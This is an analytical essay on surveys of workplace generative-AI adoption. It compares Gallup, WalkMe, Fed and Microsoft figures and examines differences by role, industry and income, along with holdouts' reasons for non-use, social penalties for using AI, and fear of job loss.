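The most alarming numbers come from WalkMe's survey, which reported that 54% of workers had bypassed AI tools and done a task manually at least once in the past 30 days, and that another 33% had not used AI at all. *Most of you are rejecting AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026), an article in Fortune, combined the two figures and reported that roughly eight in ten enterprise workers were avoiding or actively rejecting AI.

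The shares actually add up to 87%, but they should not be added to measure rejection of AI. The 54% who bypassed AI "at least once" include anyone who uses it all day but writes one difficult email unaided. That is hardly rejection, and may be good judgment. The same survey found that at least 45% of workers had used AI tools their employer had not approved, which is hard to reconcile with widespread rejection of the technology. WalkMe also has an interest in the result, because it sells a product meant to get employees to use workplace software.

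WalkMe's 33% figure for non-users is more useful, and it roughly matches Gallup's figure for similar workers. Half of all US employees were non-users in February, but WalkMe surveyed only office and hybrid workers at large employers. Kemp reported that 66% of employees whose jobs could be done remotely, most of them desk jobs, used AI in late 2025, which leaves 34% as non-users.

A second Gallup study found less AI use than the quarterly survey. Chalfant (2026), in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*, reported in October that 28% of US employees used AI at least weekly and 54% had not used it at work. In the August survey, 32% used it a few times a week or more, which is a stricter threshold, and 47% were non-users. The difference is probably due to who answered. Gallup's *The American Job Quality Study* (2026), the source of Chalfant's numbers, covers more than 17,000 workers,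 including people who are not on a regular payroll, such as contractors, while the quarterly survey covers people who work for organizations. The questions may also have differed in wording or timing.

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run the main academic series, a quarterly online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. They ask employed respondents whether they use generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, for their job (*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026). Gallup's definition is much broader and, according to Makridis, includes any case in which a computer does or enhances a task that a person normally performs. In January and February 2026, nearly the same weeks as Gallup's survey, 43% of workers said they used AI on the job, TechInformed reported. That is seven points below Gallup's 50%,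 as one might expect from a narrower definition.

Most of the remaining differences between surveys reflect how much use each one requires. In the second quarter of 2026, 15% of employees told Gallup they used AI daily, and 30% used it at least a few times a week. In the economists' survey, 39.2% of employed adults had used generative AI for work at least once in the past week, according to the St. Louis Fed. Gallup's loosest category, a few times a year or more, was 52%. A June poll published by the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative fits this pattern slightly less well, with three in ten workers using AI at least weekly, close to Gallup's figure for use at least a few times a week.

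The economists also ask how much working time people spend using AI, which Gallup does not. The St. Louis Fed reported that people used generative AI for 6.3% of all work hours by the spring of 2026, up from 4.1% in 2024. If the 39.2% who had used it in the past week accounted for all of those hours and worked about as long as everyone else, they used AI for about 16% of their working time, or about six hours in a 40-hour week.

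### Whether adoption lags across major economies

Jones's claim that adoption "still lags across major economies" needs evidence from outside the United States. Jones describes the lag only as real-life adoption falling behind technological progress. In that sense the claim is probably true everywhere, because AI models improve faster than most companies can reorganize work around them. It is less clear that adoption is low in all major economies, or low for the same reasons.

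Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, combined surveys of workers and firms from 2025 and 2026. They found that AI adoption differed widely among European countries and between Europe and the United States, where it was apparently higher. The makeup of the workforce and the mix of firms explained an important share of these gaps. Adoption was also closely linked to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage workers to use AI. In a summary of the research, Bick and colleagues compare AI with earlier information technology, which American firms adopted faster and used more effectively than European ones. Between 1995 and 2025, output per hour rose by 88% in the US and by 30% in the euro area.

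Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) gives a different ranking. It estimates the share of working-age people who used a generative AI product in the second half of 2025.

| Country | Share of working-age people using generative AI |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 64.0% |
| Singapore | 60.9% |
| France | 44.0% |
| United Kingdom | 38.9% |
| Canada | 35.0% |
| South Korea | 30.7% |
| Germany | 28.6% |
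| United States | 28.3% |
| Italy | 27.8% |

The United States came 24th. These figures count working-age people who use AI for any purpose, including people without jobs, so they don't measure adoption by employers. Microsoft estimates the shares from data its own products collect and adjusts them for differences in devices, internet access and population. The US figure looks too low. Quality Digest reported that in the economists' survey, 54.6% of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI by August 2025, nearly twice Microsoft's figure. Respondents may exaggerate, but probably not by that much.

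The evidence therefore supports only a weak version of Jones's claim. In the large Western economies that Microsoft covers, fewer than half of working-age people appear to use generative AI, and far from all American workers use it. But rates differ widely between countries, and the two sources disagree on whether the US is ahead of or behind Western Europe. The claim is also harder to support because Semafor's evidence describes the US, which may have one of the higher rates of use at work.

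### Compared with computers and the internet

Americans have adopted AI quickly compared with earlier technologies. About two years after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, 39.4% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI, and 28% were using it at work. Personal computers took three years to reach 20%. These figures, reported in VentureBeat's *Generative AI adoption surpasses early PC and internet usage, study finds*, come from the first survey by a group of economists, in August 2024. Later versions of their data show somewhat higher shares for the same month.

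The researchers attributed generative AI's faster spread than computers and the internet mainly to use at home, which has continued to grow more quickly than use at work. Between August 2024 and August 2025, according to Quality Digest, the share of adults using generative AI outside work rose from 36.0% to 48.7%, while the share using it for work rose only from 33.3% to 37.4%. Makridis writes that its spread has "matched or even outpaced" that of computers and the internet, though "matched" may be the better description of offices.

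The comparison with the PC also favors AI because AI is easier to try. In the 1980s, an employer that wanted its staff to use computers had to buy an expensive machine for each desk. People can use a chatbot on the computer or phone they already have, so a high number of users is weaker evidence of usefulness than it was for the PC.

The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) finds that in more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But only 40% of occupations have at least half of their workers using it, and less than 3% of job tasks have at least half of the people who perform them using AI for them.

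## Who uses AI often and who does not

Frequent AI use is most common among leaders, high earners and people who work in technology or finance. But most occupations are also divided between people who use AI often and people who do not, so job titles and salaries explain only part of the difference.

### Differences by role

Kemp found that in organizations that make AI tools available, 67% of leaders were frequent users in February 2026, compared with 52% of managers, 50% of project managers and 46% of individual contributors. Kemp attributes the differences partly to the fact that leaders and managers more often work at a desk, writing, planning, analyzing and communicating, which are tasks that mainstream AI tools are good at helping with.

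The rates for the whole workforce are much lower. Makridis puts frequent use in early 2026 in the low 40s for senior leaders and the low 20s for individual contributors. These figures include people whose employers offer no AI, and few of them use it often. Suppose that 45% of individual contributors had AI tools available, that 46% of those people used AI frequently, and that 4% of everyone else did. The overall rate would be

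0.45 × 46% + 0.55 × 4% ≈ 23%.

Leaders probably also have better access to AI tools. If 42% of all leaders were frequent users, and the rate among leaders without AI tools was the same 4%, about 60% of leaders would have had tools available. More than 4% of leaders without official tools may be frequent users, which would lower the estimate.

In 2023, 16% of senior leaders and 8% of individual contributors were frequent users. That 8-point gap has since grown to about 20 points, though senior leaders are still about twice as likely as individual contributors to be frequent users.

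### Differences by industry, occupation and income

Daily use is concentrated in a few industries. Gallup found that in August 2026, 44% of employees in technology used AI every day, as did 29% in finance and 24% in professional services. In the other seven industries, the share ranged from 8% to 17%.

The ranking was similar for frequent use in early 2026. Makridis reports rates of roughly 60% in technology, 30% in education, 20% in retail and 15% in hospitality, travel and food. The gap widened between mid-2025 and the following winter, as frequent use rose by 9 or 10 percentage points in finance and technology and barely changed in hospitality. Frequent use was only slightly lower among government employees than in the private sector, in the mid-20s compared with about 29%.

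Makridis's occupation figures also show how many people fall between the extremes. The last column below is the remainder after subtracting the other two.

| Occupations, early 2026 | Frequent users | Infrequent users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 57% | 24% | 19% |
| Business and finance | 44% | 30% | 26% |
| Science, arts and media, education, law | 28–35% | 26–31% | About 40% |
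| Personal care, transport | Under 15% | Under 10% | Over 75% |

About 46% of employees with household incomes of $180,000 or more were frequent users, compared with about 19% of those below $48,000. The rate was about 20% between $48,000 and $90,000, then rose to about 26% and 33% in the next two brackets. Because Makridis's chart uses household income, a poorly paid employee with a well-paid spouse can land in a high bracket, so the differences by personal salary may be larger.

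Infrequent use varies much less with income than frequent use does. In 2023, most income groups had frequent-use rates between 8% and 11%, so nearly all of today's gap opened within three years, as higher earners took up regular use faster.

Other surveys show the same divisions. Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026) reports that 54% of white-collar workers used AI at work at least monthly, compared with 21% of blue-collar workers. In *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) found that 74% of workers with a graduate degree used AI monthly, compared with 30% of high school graduates. The 20,275 workers they surveyed were volunteers from online panels, so the exact percentages are less reliable than Gallup's, but sampling problems are unlikely to produce a 44-point gap.

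### How much occupational exposure explains

Many of these differences could come down to what people do all day. Economists measure this with occupational exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI can help with. In the best-known version, which Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024, a task counts as exposed if a language model could at least double a worker's productivity at it. An occupation's score is then

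exposed tasks ÷ all tasks.

A job with 12 exposed tasks out of 20 would score 0.6. The scores describe what AI could do, whether or not employees use it.

The working paper behind the St. Louis Fed article on AI and job tasks tests such scores against what nearly 14,000 workers said they did. The best score explained about half of the variation in AI adoption between occupations. The results depended heavily on assumptions about how capable AI is. The Eloundou measure explained less than 5% of the variation under its most cautious assumptions and 50% under its most generous.

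Exposure predicts an occupation's rate of AI use much better than it predicts whether an individual worker uses AI. A worker's exact occupation explained less than 18% of the variation in who used AI, and exposure scores explained between 8% and 9%. Even if exposure correctly predicts that half the workers in an occupation use AI, their job title doesn't help identify which workers do.

Still, 18% is a bigger share than it seems, because the share of variation explained tends to be low when the outcome is yes or no. Suppose 45% of workers use AI, and we divide the workforce into two groups of occupations with equal numbers of workers. The division would explain 17.6% of the variation in use if the rates in the two groups were about 24% and 66%, and 8% if they were about 31% and 59%. So occupation matters a great deal, and exposure accounts for roughly half of its effect, but the low group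 still includes many users and the high group many non-users.

Some occupations depart sharply from their predicted rates.

| Occupation | Predicted to use AI | Actually use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54% | 8% |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 61% | 17% |
| Bank tellers | 52% | 18% |
| Chief executives | 52% | 80% |
| Special education teachers | 39% | 71% |
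| Construction equipment operators | 20% | 61% |

The economists suggest that clerical workers may have weaker technical skills and face privacy or compliance rules, while people with more freedom over their work find uses that the scores do not reflect. The chief executives' AI use fits that explanation and suggests that leaders use AI more than their tasks alone would predict.

I would not rely much on the result for construction equipment operators. The paper includes any occupation with at least 20 respondents, and for a group that small, a result near 60% has a margin of error of about 21 points. A list of the largest surprises among hundreds of occupations is bound to include some flukes. The low rates for clerical jobs are more convincing because they appear in several similar occupations.

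European evidence also suggests that freedom at work matters for AI use. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) uses face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 countries in 2024, when 12% used generative AI for their jobs. An occupation's exposure to AI strongly predicted whether workers used it. This link was stronger among people with a university-level education, people whose work involved abstract problems, and people with a say in workplace decisions, but it did not vary with workplace size. Men used AI more than women, and the gap was concentrated in the most exposed occupations, where workers had the most to gain from using it.

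Age, education and sex explain little of the remaining difference in AI use, according to the St. Louis Fed. Experience with AI seems to matter more. Workers who had used generative AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks than newer users did, even among people doing similar work. The economists think learning to use AI takes some effort at first, but workers then find it easier to apply to other tasks. The pattern could also arise because people who find AI useful keep using it and the rest give up.

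### What frequent users do with AI

Frequent users also use AI in more ways. In Gallup's May 2026 survey, Kemp found that they were more likely than infrequent users to report each type of use in the questionnaire. The relative differences were largest for specialized work.

| Use of AI | Frequent users | Infrequent users |
|---|---|---|
| Coding assistance | 22% | 8% |
| Automating tasks or processes | 21% | 8% |
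| Task, scheduling or project management | 21% | 9% |

These rates imply that frequent users made up about four fifths of the people using AI to code at work, since 52% of employees used AI in May and 30% used it frequently.

Most frequent users (78%) did not use AI for coding. Among all AI users, the most common uses were writing and editing (51%), search or research (49%) and general help with problems (39%). Some of the largest percentage-point gaps between frequent and infrequent users were in these everyday uses.

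Kemp concludes that frequent users apply AI to tasks more closely tied to a specific part of their job. That is probably true, but the job itself may determine how often they use AI. A software developer has code to write every day, whereas a school principal who uses AI for the annual budget may have no reason to use it again for months. Simply providing a coding tool wouldn't make the principal a frequent user. Gallup also finds that people who use AI for more purposes report larger productivity gains, but it is similarly unclear which causes the other.

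### AI users tend to have better jobs

In October 2026, Gallup published further evidence that people who use AI at work were better off to begin with. The American Job Quality Study, which Gallup runs with the nonprofit Jobs for the Future and other partners, classifies 41% of US workers as having "quality jobs," based on pay and benefits, safety and respect, opportunities to grow, a voice in decisions, and control over schedules and workload. Gallup reports that 52% of employees who used AI at least weekly had such jobs, compared with 32% of those who never used it.

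Chalfant took the results as a sign that AI has so far mainly benefited people likely to be in senior positions. Gallup's Jeffrey Jones (2026), in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, similarly described AI users as more likely to "already hold" quality jobs. That is more plausible than AI having made the jobs good, since starting to use a chatbot rarely improves a person's pay or schedule.

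The relationship between job quality and AI use partly follows from how a quality job is defined. The definition includes influence over decisions such as how the employer introduces technology, and control over how work gets done. Henseke's results suggest that people with that kind of influence are more likely to use AI.

The published percentages also allow a rough estimate for employees who have used AI at work but do so less than weekly. Weekly users were 28% of employees and those who had never used AI were 54%, which leaves 18% in between. If 41% of employees overall had quality jobs, the rate in the middle group would be

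(41 − 0.28 × 52 − 0.54 × 32) ÷ 0.18 ≈ 51%.

Rounding could change this by several points, and the 41% covers all workers, not just employees. Even so, people who use AI occasionally seem to have jobs about as good as those of regular users. The difference is larger between people who have used AI at work and people who never have.

### Layoffs and AI use

In Gallup's February data, people who were out of work because of a layoff were less likely to use AI than employed people. James and Pendell's *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing* reports that 62% of the laid-off were non-users and 22% were frequent users, compared with 50% and 28% of the employed.

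The difference in layoff risk between more and less frequent AI users was largest in technology. The Spokesman-Review's *Tech workers who don’t embrace AI face triple the layoff risk* reports that Gallup used a statistical model to estimate the probability of being laid off at 18% for technology workers who used AI less than monthly and about 6% for those who used it at least monthly.

The model estimates how likely a person with given characteristics is to be among the laid-off people in Gallup's sample, who numbered 660 of more than 23,000 respondents, or about 3%. These probabilities are not annual layoff rates. The result for technology also rests on few cases. James and Pendell report that 13% of the laid-off had worked in that industry, which would be about 86 people, divided between those who had used AI at least monthly and those who had not. That is enough to support the claim that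 the two risks differ, but "three times" is a rough estimate.

Timing complicates the raw comparison of 62% with 50%. The laid-off respondents had left their jobs at various points, 80% of them within the past year, while AI use was rising quickly. In the second quarter of 2025, 60% of all employees were non-users and 19% were frequent users, so the laid-off respondents look much like the workforce several months before the survey. If their answers describe their last job, they could report lower use than current employees even if AI had nothing to do with who was let go.

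James and Pendell say that the pattern held after they accounted for time since the layoff, age, education and type of industry, which should remove some of the timing problem. But their list does not include occupation or job performance. Technology companies also employ recruiters, salespeople and support staff, who may use AI less than programmers do and may be laid off first when a company stops growing. In that case, the employer would have chosen which jobs to cut without considering who used AI.

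The comparison also leaves out people who lost a job and quickly found another, because Gallup counted them as employed. AI users may find new work faster, since some hiring managers look for AI skills. If so, they would be underrepresented among laid-off respondents even if employers laid them off as often as other workers.

A causal effect is still possible. Jim Harter, Gallup's chief scientist for workplace management, suggested to the newspaper that AI users may get more done, or that employers may be watching how often people use the tools. Harter opposed judging employees by how much they use AI because that would encourage them to use it for its own sake. James and Pendell acknowledge that differences in skills or type of role might explain the gap, but their article still describes regular users as seeming "more insulated from layoffs." Workers who took that as advice would be assuming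 that using AI protects their jobs.

Only about seven of the 660 laid-off workers (1%) named AI or automation when asked to explain in their own words the main reason they lost their job. Most gave more general explanations, such as restructuring, cost-cutting or the elimination of their role. James and Pendell point out that AI may have influenced some of those decisions without the workers knowing.

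Employers give a very different account. They cited AI for about 40% of the job cuts announced in one recent month, more than any other reason, according to figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas reported by The Spokesman-Review. Announced cuts are plans, whereas many of Gallup's respondents had lost their jobs months earlier. Executives may also prefer to blame new technology rather than weak sales. The true share is probably between 1% and 40%, a range too wide to be very useful.

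### Two camps or a continuum

In February 2026, about 22% of all employees were infrequent users of AI at work, a group between the frequent users and the non-users. Non-users are a fairly distinct group, since most of them never use AI at all.

Makridis found that 43% of the employees Gallup surveyed more than once changed groups at least once. From one survey to the next, about 75% of non-users and 77% of frequent users stayed in the same group, but only 55% of infrequent users did. Imprecise answers probably account for some of this movement.

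A large group of infrequent users can persist while its members keep changing. Makridis finds that, on average, 16% of non-users and 16% of frequent users become infrequent users by the next survey. If the average rates of movement between all three groups continued indefinitely, the workforce would settle at about 43% frequent users, 26% infrequent users and 31% non-users. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, since the rates have changed over time and the surveys were not evenly spaced.

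In Makridis's analysis, employees who thought AI or other automation was likely to eliminate their job within five years were 9 to 15 percentage points more likely to use AI frequently, so "enthusiast" is a poor description of many frequent users.

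## Why employees with access to AI do not use it

In its February survey, Gallup asked employees who have access to AI but do not use it why they don't. It also put the question to infrequent users whose employers make AI available. Respondents could choose more than one answer. Kemp published percentages for four reasons, and O'Brien and Sanders gave rounded figures for two more, but only for nonusers.

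| Reason | Holdouts | Infrequent users with access | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer to keep working the way they do now | 46% | 36% | 10 points |
| Concerned about data privacy, security or compliance | 43% | 38% | 5 points |
| Ethically opposed to using AI | 43% | 25% | 18 points |
| Do not believe AI can help with their work | 39% | 22% | 17 points |
| Have used AI at work and don't find it helpful | About 25% | – | – |
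| Do not feel prepared to use AI effectively | About 20% | – | – |

The percentages for the six reasons add up to about 216%, so employees who had access to AI but didn't use it gave at least two reasons on average. An employer that addressed one reason would often still face another.

Some holdouts also said they feared being replaced. This fear probably ranks below the four main reasons, since O'Brien and Sanders describe it as "less of a reason" for forgoing AI. Jones also mentions it, but neither source gives a figure.

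Holdouts differ most from infrequent users in their ethical opposition to AI and doubts about its usefulness, each of which is over 1.7 times as common among holdouts. Habit and privacy concerns are nearly as common among infrequent users as among holdouts, so they may limit how much people use AI without explaining why some never start. Gallup doesn't give the size of either group, but if each had about 2,000 respondents, chance could produce a gap of about 4 points. The gaps for ethics and usefulness are far larger, while the gap for privacy is barely larger.

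People do not always give their real reasons for not using AI. Someone who never got around to trying it may say they are ethically opposed because that sounds more respectable.

Jones wrote that nearly half of the workers who weren't using AI had ethical objections "or" concerns about data privacy and security. Gallup's 43% applies to each reason separately. If the same people gave both reasons, 43% of holdouts gave at least one of them, and if nobody gave both, 86% did. If the two reasons were unrelated, the share would be

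1 − (0.57 × 0.57) ≈ 68%.

Jones's sentence is therefore accurate only if the two groups overlap almost completely, or if readers take "nearly half" to apply to each reason separately. It also describes all non-users rather than only holdouts. Jones's text makes holdouts look more anxious than they are because it leaves out their most common reason, a preference for current ways of working, but includes fear of replacement and feeling unprepared, which fewer of them chose.

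### Habit, pride and lack of skill

The most common reason, that employees prefer to work the way they do now, is also the least informative, because it comes close to restating that they don't use AI. Open-ended answers give a better idea of the reasons for that preference. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025) asked scientists who write code for their research why they didn't regularly use AI for it, and sorted 210 written answers by theme. In 45 answers (21%), scientists said they wanted to be self-reliant, for example by understanding their code or becoming better programmers. In 21, they were content with the tools they already had, and in 9 they enjoyed writing code. Any of these scientists could have chosen Gallup's option about preferring their current way of working.

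Most of the scientists worked at American universities and many were graduate students, who have more reason than most employees to care about learning a skill. But a contract administrator in Maryland showed the same pride when she told O'Brien and Sanders that she makes her own PowerPoint slides because it took her time to hone that skill. She uses AI weekly for mundane tasks, so she avoids it for only some of her work.

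Lack of skill seems to matter less among Gallup's holdouts than in some other groups. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), a study of Italians, found that 40.5% of 373 people who didn't use chatbots either hadn't heard of them or didn't know how to use them. The rest had decided against chatbots or saw little use for them. Among those who lacked knowledge, 70.2% wanted help understanding and using the tools. Of the deliberate non-users, 31.9% had no interest in ever using one. The study wasn't limited to use at work. American employees whose organizations supply AI have probably had more chances to learn about it, which could explain why only about a fifth of holdouts feel unprepared.

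*An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025) reports that the most common reason software engineers gave for not using AI was a lack of skills or time, at 23%. Only 38 people answered, so the margin of error is about 13 points and the ranking of reasons is only weak evidence. The paper's stated margin of less than half a point is far too narrow.

### What "ethically opposed" covers

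The scientists' answers show which ethical objections they had, a detail missing from Gallup's 43%. Ethics tied with self-reliance as their most common theme, with each appearing in 45 of 210 answers. Many of the objections concerned the environmental impact of training and running AI models. Others were about the AI industry. One scientist accused AI companies of "highly immoral practices," and another called the training of AI "basically theft," because developers train models on other people's work.

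An employer can do little about most of these objections. It can promise not to replace anyone or to keep customer data safe, but it can't change how an AI supplier collected training data. If the employer encourages more AI use, a holdout who objects to the industry may see that as part of the problem too.

Other people's ethical concerns include their own career prospects. *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI* (2025) found that 30% of product managers without management duties had ethical concerns about using AI. Some worried about the environment, or about biases in AI output that they didn't know how to correct. Others worried about losing skills, having little room to grow or being replaced, and one feared becoming "a data entry monkey." If Gallup's respondents define ethics as loosely, some of the 43% fear for their jobs.

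Ethical opposition to AI makes employees less likely to use it, but some employees with ethical concerns still do. In the same study, 72% of the product managers thought AI improved the quality of their work. In Gallup's survey, a quarter of employees who have access to AI but use it infrequently say they are ethically opposed to it. They may make exceptions for dull tasks, or their managers may expect them to use it.

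The share of people who object on ethical grounds also depends on how researchers ask. Gallup's respondents seem to have chosen from a list, which can lead people to tick reasons they wouldn't have thought of themselves. The scientists had to think of their own reasons, and the share who raised ethics was half as large. Ethics was still one of their two leading reasons, so the list can't have created the objection. The objection is much rarer in some other groups. Fewer than one in ten of the software engineers who didn't use AI mentioned it.

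### Whether doubts about usefulness fit the work

Of the employees who have access to AI but don't use it, 39% don't believe it can help with their work. Some of them are surely right, and Kemp makes the same point. AI is of little use to someone who spends the day lifting patients or laying pipe. But if the nature of the work were the main reason people don't use AI, those who do the same tasks should mostly make the same choice.

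The working paper behind the St. Louis Fed article on AI and job tasks provides a way to test this. In its model, a worker uses AI for a task when

G ≥ T + P + E.

G is the productivity gain that AI offers on the task. T is the obstacles that come with the task, such as confidential data. P is the obstacles particular to the person, such as weak computer skills or a dislike of AI, and E is everything else. A non-user who says AI can't help is claiming that G is low. If that is the usual reason for not using AI, we should be able to predict fairly well who uses it from the task alone.

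The task a worker is doing explains only a small part of whether they use AI for it. The economists analyzed 55,634 worker-task combinations, and the task alone explained about 11% of the variation in AI use. When they also accounted for each worker's general tendency to use or avoid AI, the model explained 44%. Some people use AI for much of what they do, while others doing similar work hardly use it at all. Therefore, many nonusers who see no use for AI in their work probably have counterparts elsewhere who use it for the same tasks.

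This evidence is weaker for employees who have access to AI but don't use it than for workers in general. The survey covers people with and without access to AI at work, so some of the apparent personal differences are differences between employers. Two people with nominally the same task can also do it in different ways. In 42 of the answers from scientists, the respondents said they programmed too little, or wrote programs too simple, for an AI tool to be worth learning. One found it easier to write programs of under 100 lines without AI. AI may help a colleague who maintains a huge program but not that scientist, even though both write code.

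Some of the doubts come from experience. About a quarter of holdouts have used AI at work and don't find it helpful. Even if all of them are among the 39% who doubt AI's usefulness, about 14% of holdouts, or over a third of the doubters, have doubts without reporting a disappointing trial at work. They may have tried AI at home or watched a colleague struggle with it, or they may be guessing.

Those who gave up on AI often had specific complaints. The scientists complained in 41 answers that the tools saved no time and in 40 that the output was unreliable. One scientist lost hours because ChatGPT had written a call to a software function that did not exist. But a tool can fail at one task and be useful for another in the same job. A lawyer told O'Brien and Sanders that she uses ChatGPT to make her letters more diplomatic, but that it invents things when she does legal research with it.

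Conclusions from a disappointing trial also go out of date. The scientists answered in July and August 2025, and AI models have become much better at coding since then. Someone who gave up on an earlier model has little reason to check whether the next one is better, so they can keep an opinion that was once accurate long after that model has been replaced.

### Whether privacy fears reflect real rules

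Gallup combined data privacy, security and compliance in one answer, so a nurse whose hospital forbids pasting patient records into a chatbot would choose the same answer as an accountant who merely distrusts chatbots. The nurse is following a rule, and more encouragement to use AI shouldn't change that.

The working paper behind the St. Louis Fed article also contains indirect evidence that rules affect whether employees use AI. The economists compared predicted and actual AI use for individual tasks, as they did for occupations.

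| Task | Predicted to use AI | Actually use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Checking documents for accuracy or compliance | 28% | 8% |
| Ordering medical tests or procedures | 28% | 14% |
| Preparing health or medical documents | 28% | 15% |
| Researching laws and precedents | 28% | 50% |

The economists suggest that regulation, privacy and liability may explain the low rates in medicine and compliance, although they had no data on the rules themselves. But lawyers also have strict duties of confidentiality, and they use AI for research far more than predicted. One likely reason is that a lawyer can look up a precedent without revealing anything about the client, while a medical secretary can hardly write a patient's letter without the patient's details. The obstacle may be having to enter sensitive information into the tool, rather than working in a profession that handles it.

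Few people mention outright bans. Of the 38 software engineers who didn't use AI, 13% cited security and 10% (about four people) cited regulation or company policy. Only 10 of the scientists' 210 answers (5%) mentioned privacy. Gallup's figure for privacy is nine times as high as the scientists', while its figure for ethics is only twice as high. University researchers may handle less confidential material than bank or hospital employees. The contrast also suggests that many people recognize privacy as a concern when they see it on a list, even if it isn't the first reason they would give.

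Many people with privacy concerns use AI anyway. Of the infrequent users with access in Gallup's survey, 38% have such concerns, and they may keep sensitive material out of the tools. Unclear rules can also lead people to hide their AI use rather than stop. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), an interview study, describes an employee who used AI every day but didn't want to tell colleagues while the company's policies were still drafts. The employee believed that everyone used AI in some way and nobody admitted it.

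### The social cost of using AI

People also hide their AI use because they worry about what colleagues will think, though neither Kemp nor O'Brien and Sanders report this reason from Gallup's survey. Another employee in the interview study avoided mentioning AI to older colleagues, who would ask why she didn't look in books and do the work manually.

Experiments suggest that employees who worry about being judged for using AI are often right. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants. People expected others to see them as less competent and less motivated if they used AI at work, and others did judge AI users this way. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025), reviewers assessed identical computer code and rated the engineer's competence 9% lower on average when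 they believed the engineer had used AI. The reduction was larger for women and older workers. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) describes an experiment in which some people gave up their own money to reduce the earnings of a peer who had used a language model.

But the penalty depends on the task and on who is judging. PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price* reports that in Reif and colleagues' study of job candidates, the penalty disappeared when the job involved digital tasks well suited to AI. Frequent AI users were also less likely to think other users were lazy. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) found that in a group where AI use was already normal, programmers faced no penalty for disclosing that AI had helped them write code. The paper notes that Gai and colleagues found essentially no penalty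 among reviewers who used AI themselves. Their study found a penalty overall because only 41% of reviewers had adopted AI.

If that explanation is right, low use can sustain itself. In an office where few people use AI, those who do risk more by admitting it, and their colleagues have fewer chances to see it used well. The penalty for admitting use should shrink as more people use AI, though probably later in offices with many holdouts than in software teams.

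The best evidence that such concerns change behavior comes from a field experiment. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, paid 450 American freelancers $10 each to categorize images. They gave an initial answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. They knew that a human resources specialist would review their results and that 30% of the workers would receive an offer to repeat the job at double the pay. The specialist saw only how accurate some workers were, but for others also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

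When the specialist could see how much they relied on AI, workers switched in 26.2% of cases rather than 30.5%, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. This hurt their chances of a better-paid job, and they knew that the specialist had instructions to judge them only on how accurate they would be in the same task with the same AI help. Telling workers that the specialist knew about their strong track records made no difference.

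Almog also examined what the workers feared. At the end, they could choose which of three qualities their public feedback would highlight: effort, skill or confidence in their own judgment. When the feedback would also show how much they had relied on AI, the share choosing confidence more than doubled. They seem to have worried more about looking unsure of themselves than about looking lazy. Their fear of a penalty was realistic, at least judging by how they evaluated others. When Almog rehired some of them as evaluators, they marked a worker down slightly more for accepting three additional AI recommendations than for one wrong answer, even though their pay depended on choosing accurate people.

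Still, the freelancers who were being watched used the AI for about a quarter of their answers. Worry about being judged therefore seems to explain why people use AI less, or in secret, better than it explains why some never use it. It could also lead some secret users to hide their use from Gallup, which would then count them as holdouts. Almog cites research in which people underreported their AI use even in a low-stakes university survey. Respondents fill in Gallup's questionnaire on their own, which should reduce that pressure but not remove it.

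### Fear of losing the job

In February 2026, 18% of US employees thought it very or somewhat likely that AI or automation would eliminate their job within five years, up from 15% in 2025. Kemp reports that the share was 23% in AI-adopting organizations. Because those organizations employed 41% of the workforce, the share among everyone else must have been about

(18 − 0.41 × 23) ÷ 0.59 ≈ 15%.

Far fewer workers, only 3% to 4% in most of Gallup's surveys since 2023, have called losing their job this way "very likely," Makridis reports in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*. Gallup has since reported that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, seven points more than a year earlier. The 27% and the 18% measure different things, because people can worry about something they consider unlikely.

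Fear of displacement does not seem to be the main reason employees avoid AI. In four rounds of Gallup surveys between 2023 and early 2026, Makridis found that frequent AI users were more likely than less frequent users to say that their job was very likely to disappear. They were more than twice as likely to say so in most rounds, and the gap was widest in 2024, at 6.7 percentage points.

People who don't use AI at work also seem less afraid of losing their jobs to it. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, asked American workers for the percentage chance that generative AI would cost them their job within two years. The average answer was 25% among people who used AI at work and 18% among those who didn't. Among non-users, 53% put the risk below 5%, compared with 40% of users. Timing may account for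 some of the difference, because the economists asked non-users only in the last of their six survey rounds, in March 2026.

Hartley and colleagues think workers become afraid when they see what AI can do. Within the same broad occupation and demographic group, each additional ten hours of weekly AI use was associated with a 3.2-point higher estimate of the risk. The more fearful users were more likely to use AI for programming, mathematics or designing technology, while nearly half of the less fearful used it for writing, compared with about a third of the more fearful. Watching AI do the central part of your job is presumably more unsettling than having it edit an email. But the fear could also come first, if frightened workers use AI more to make themselves harder to replace.

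The same paper found no statistically significant effect of generative AI on layoffs or job postings in the occupations most exposed to it, so people seem to fear more job losses than have occurred.

Averages show only the net result, so fear could still keep some people away from AI while pushing others toward it. An employee might refuse to use AI for fear of training a replacement. There is little evidence that refusing protects anyone, and the laid-off people in Gallup's survey had used AI less than employed people. Fear plausibly explains a minority of holdouts, as O'Brien and Sanders' wording suggests, but it can't explain most non-use.

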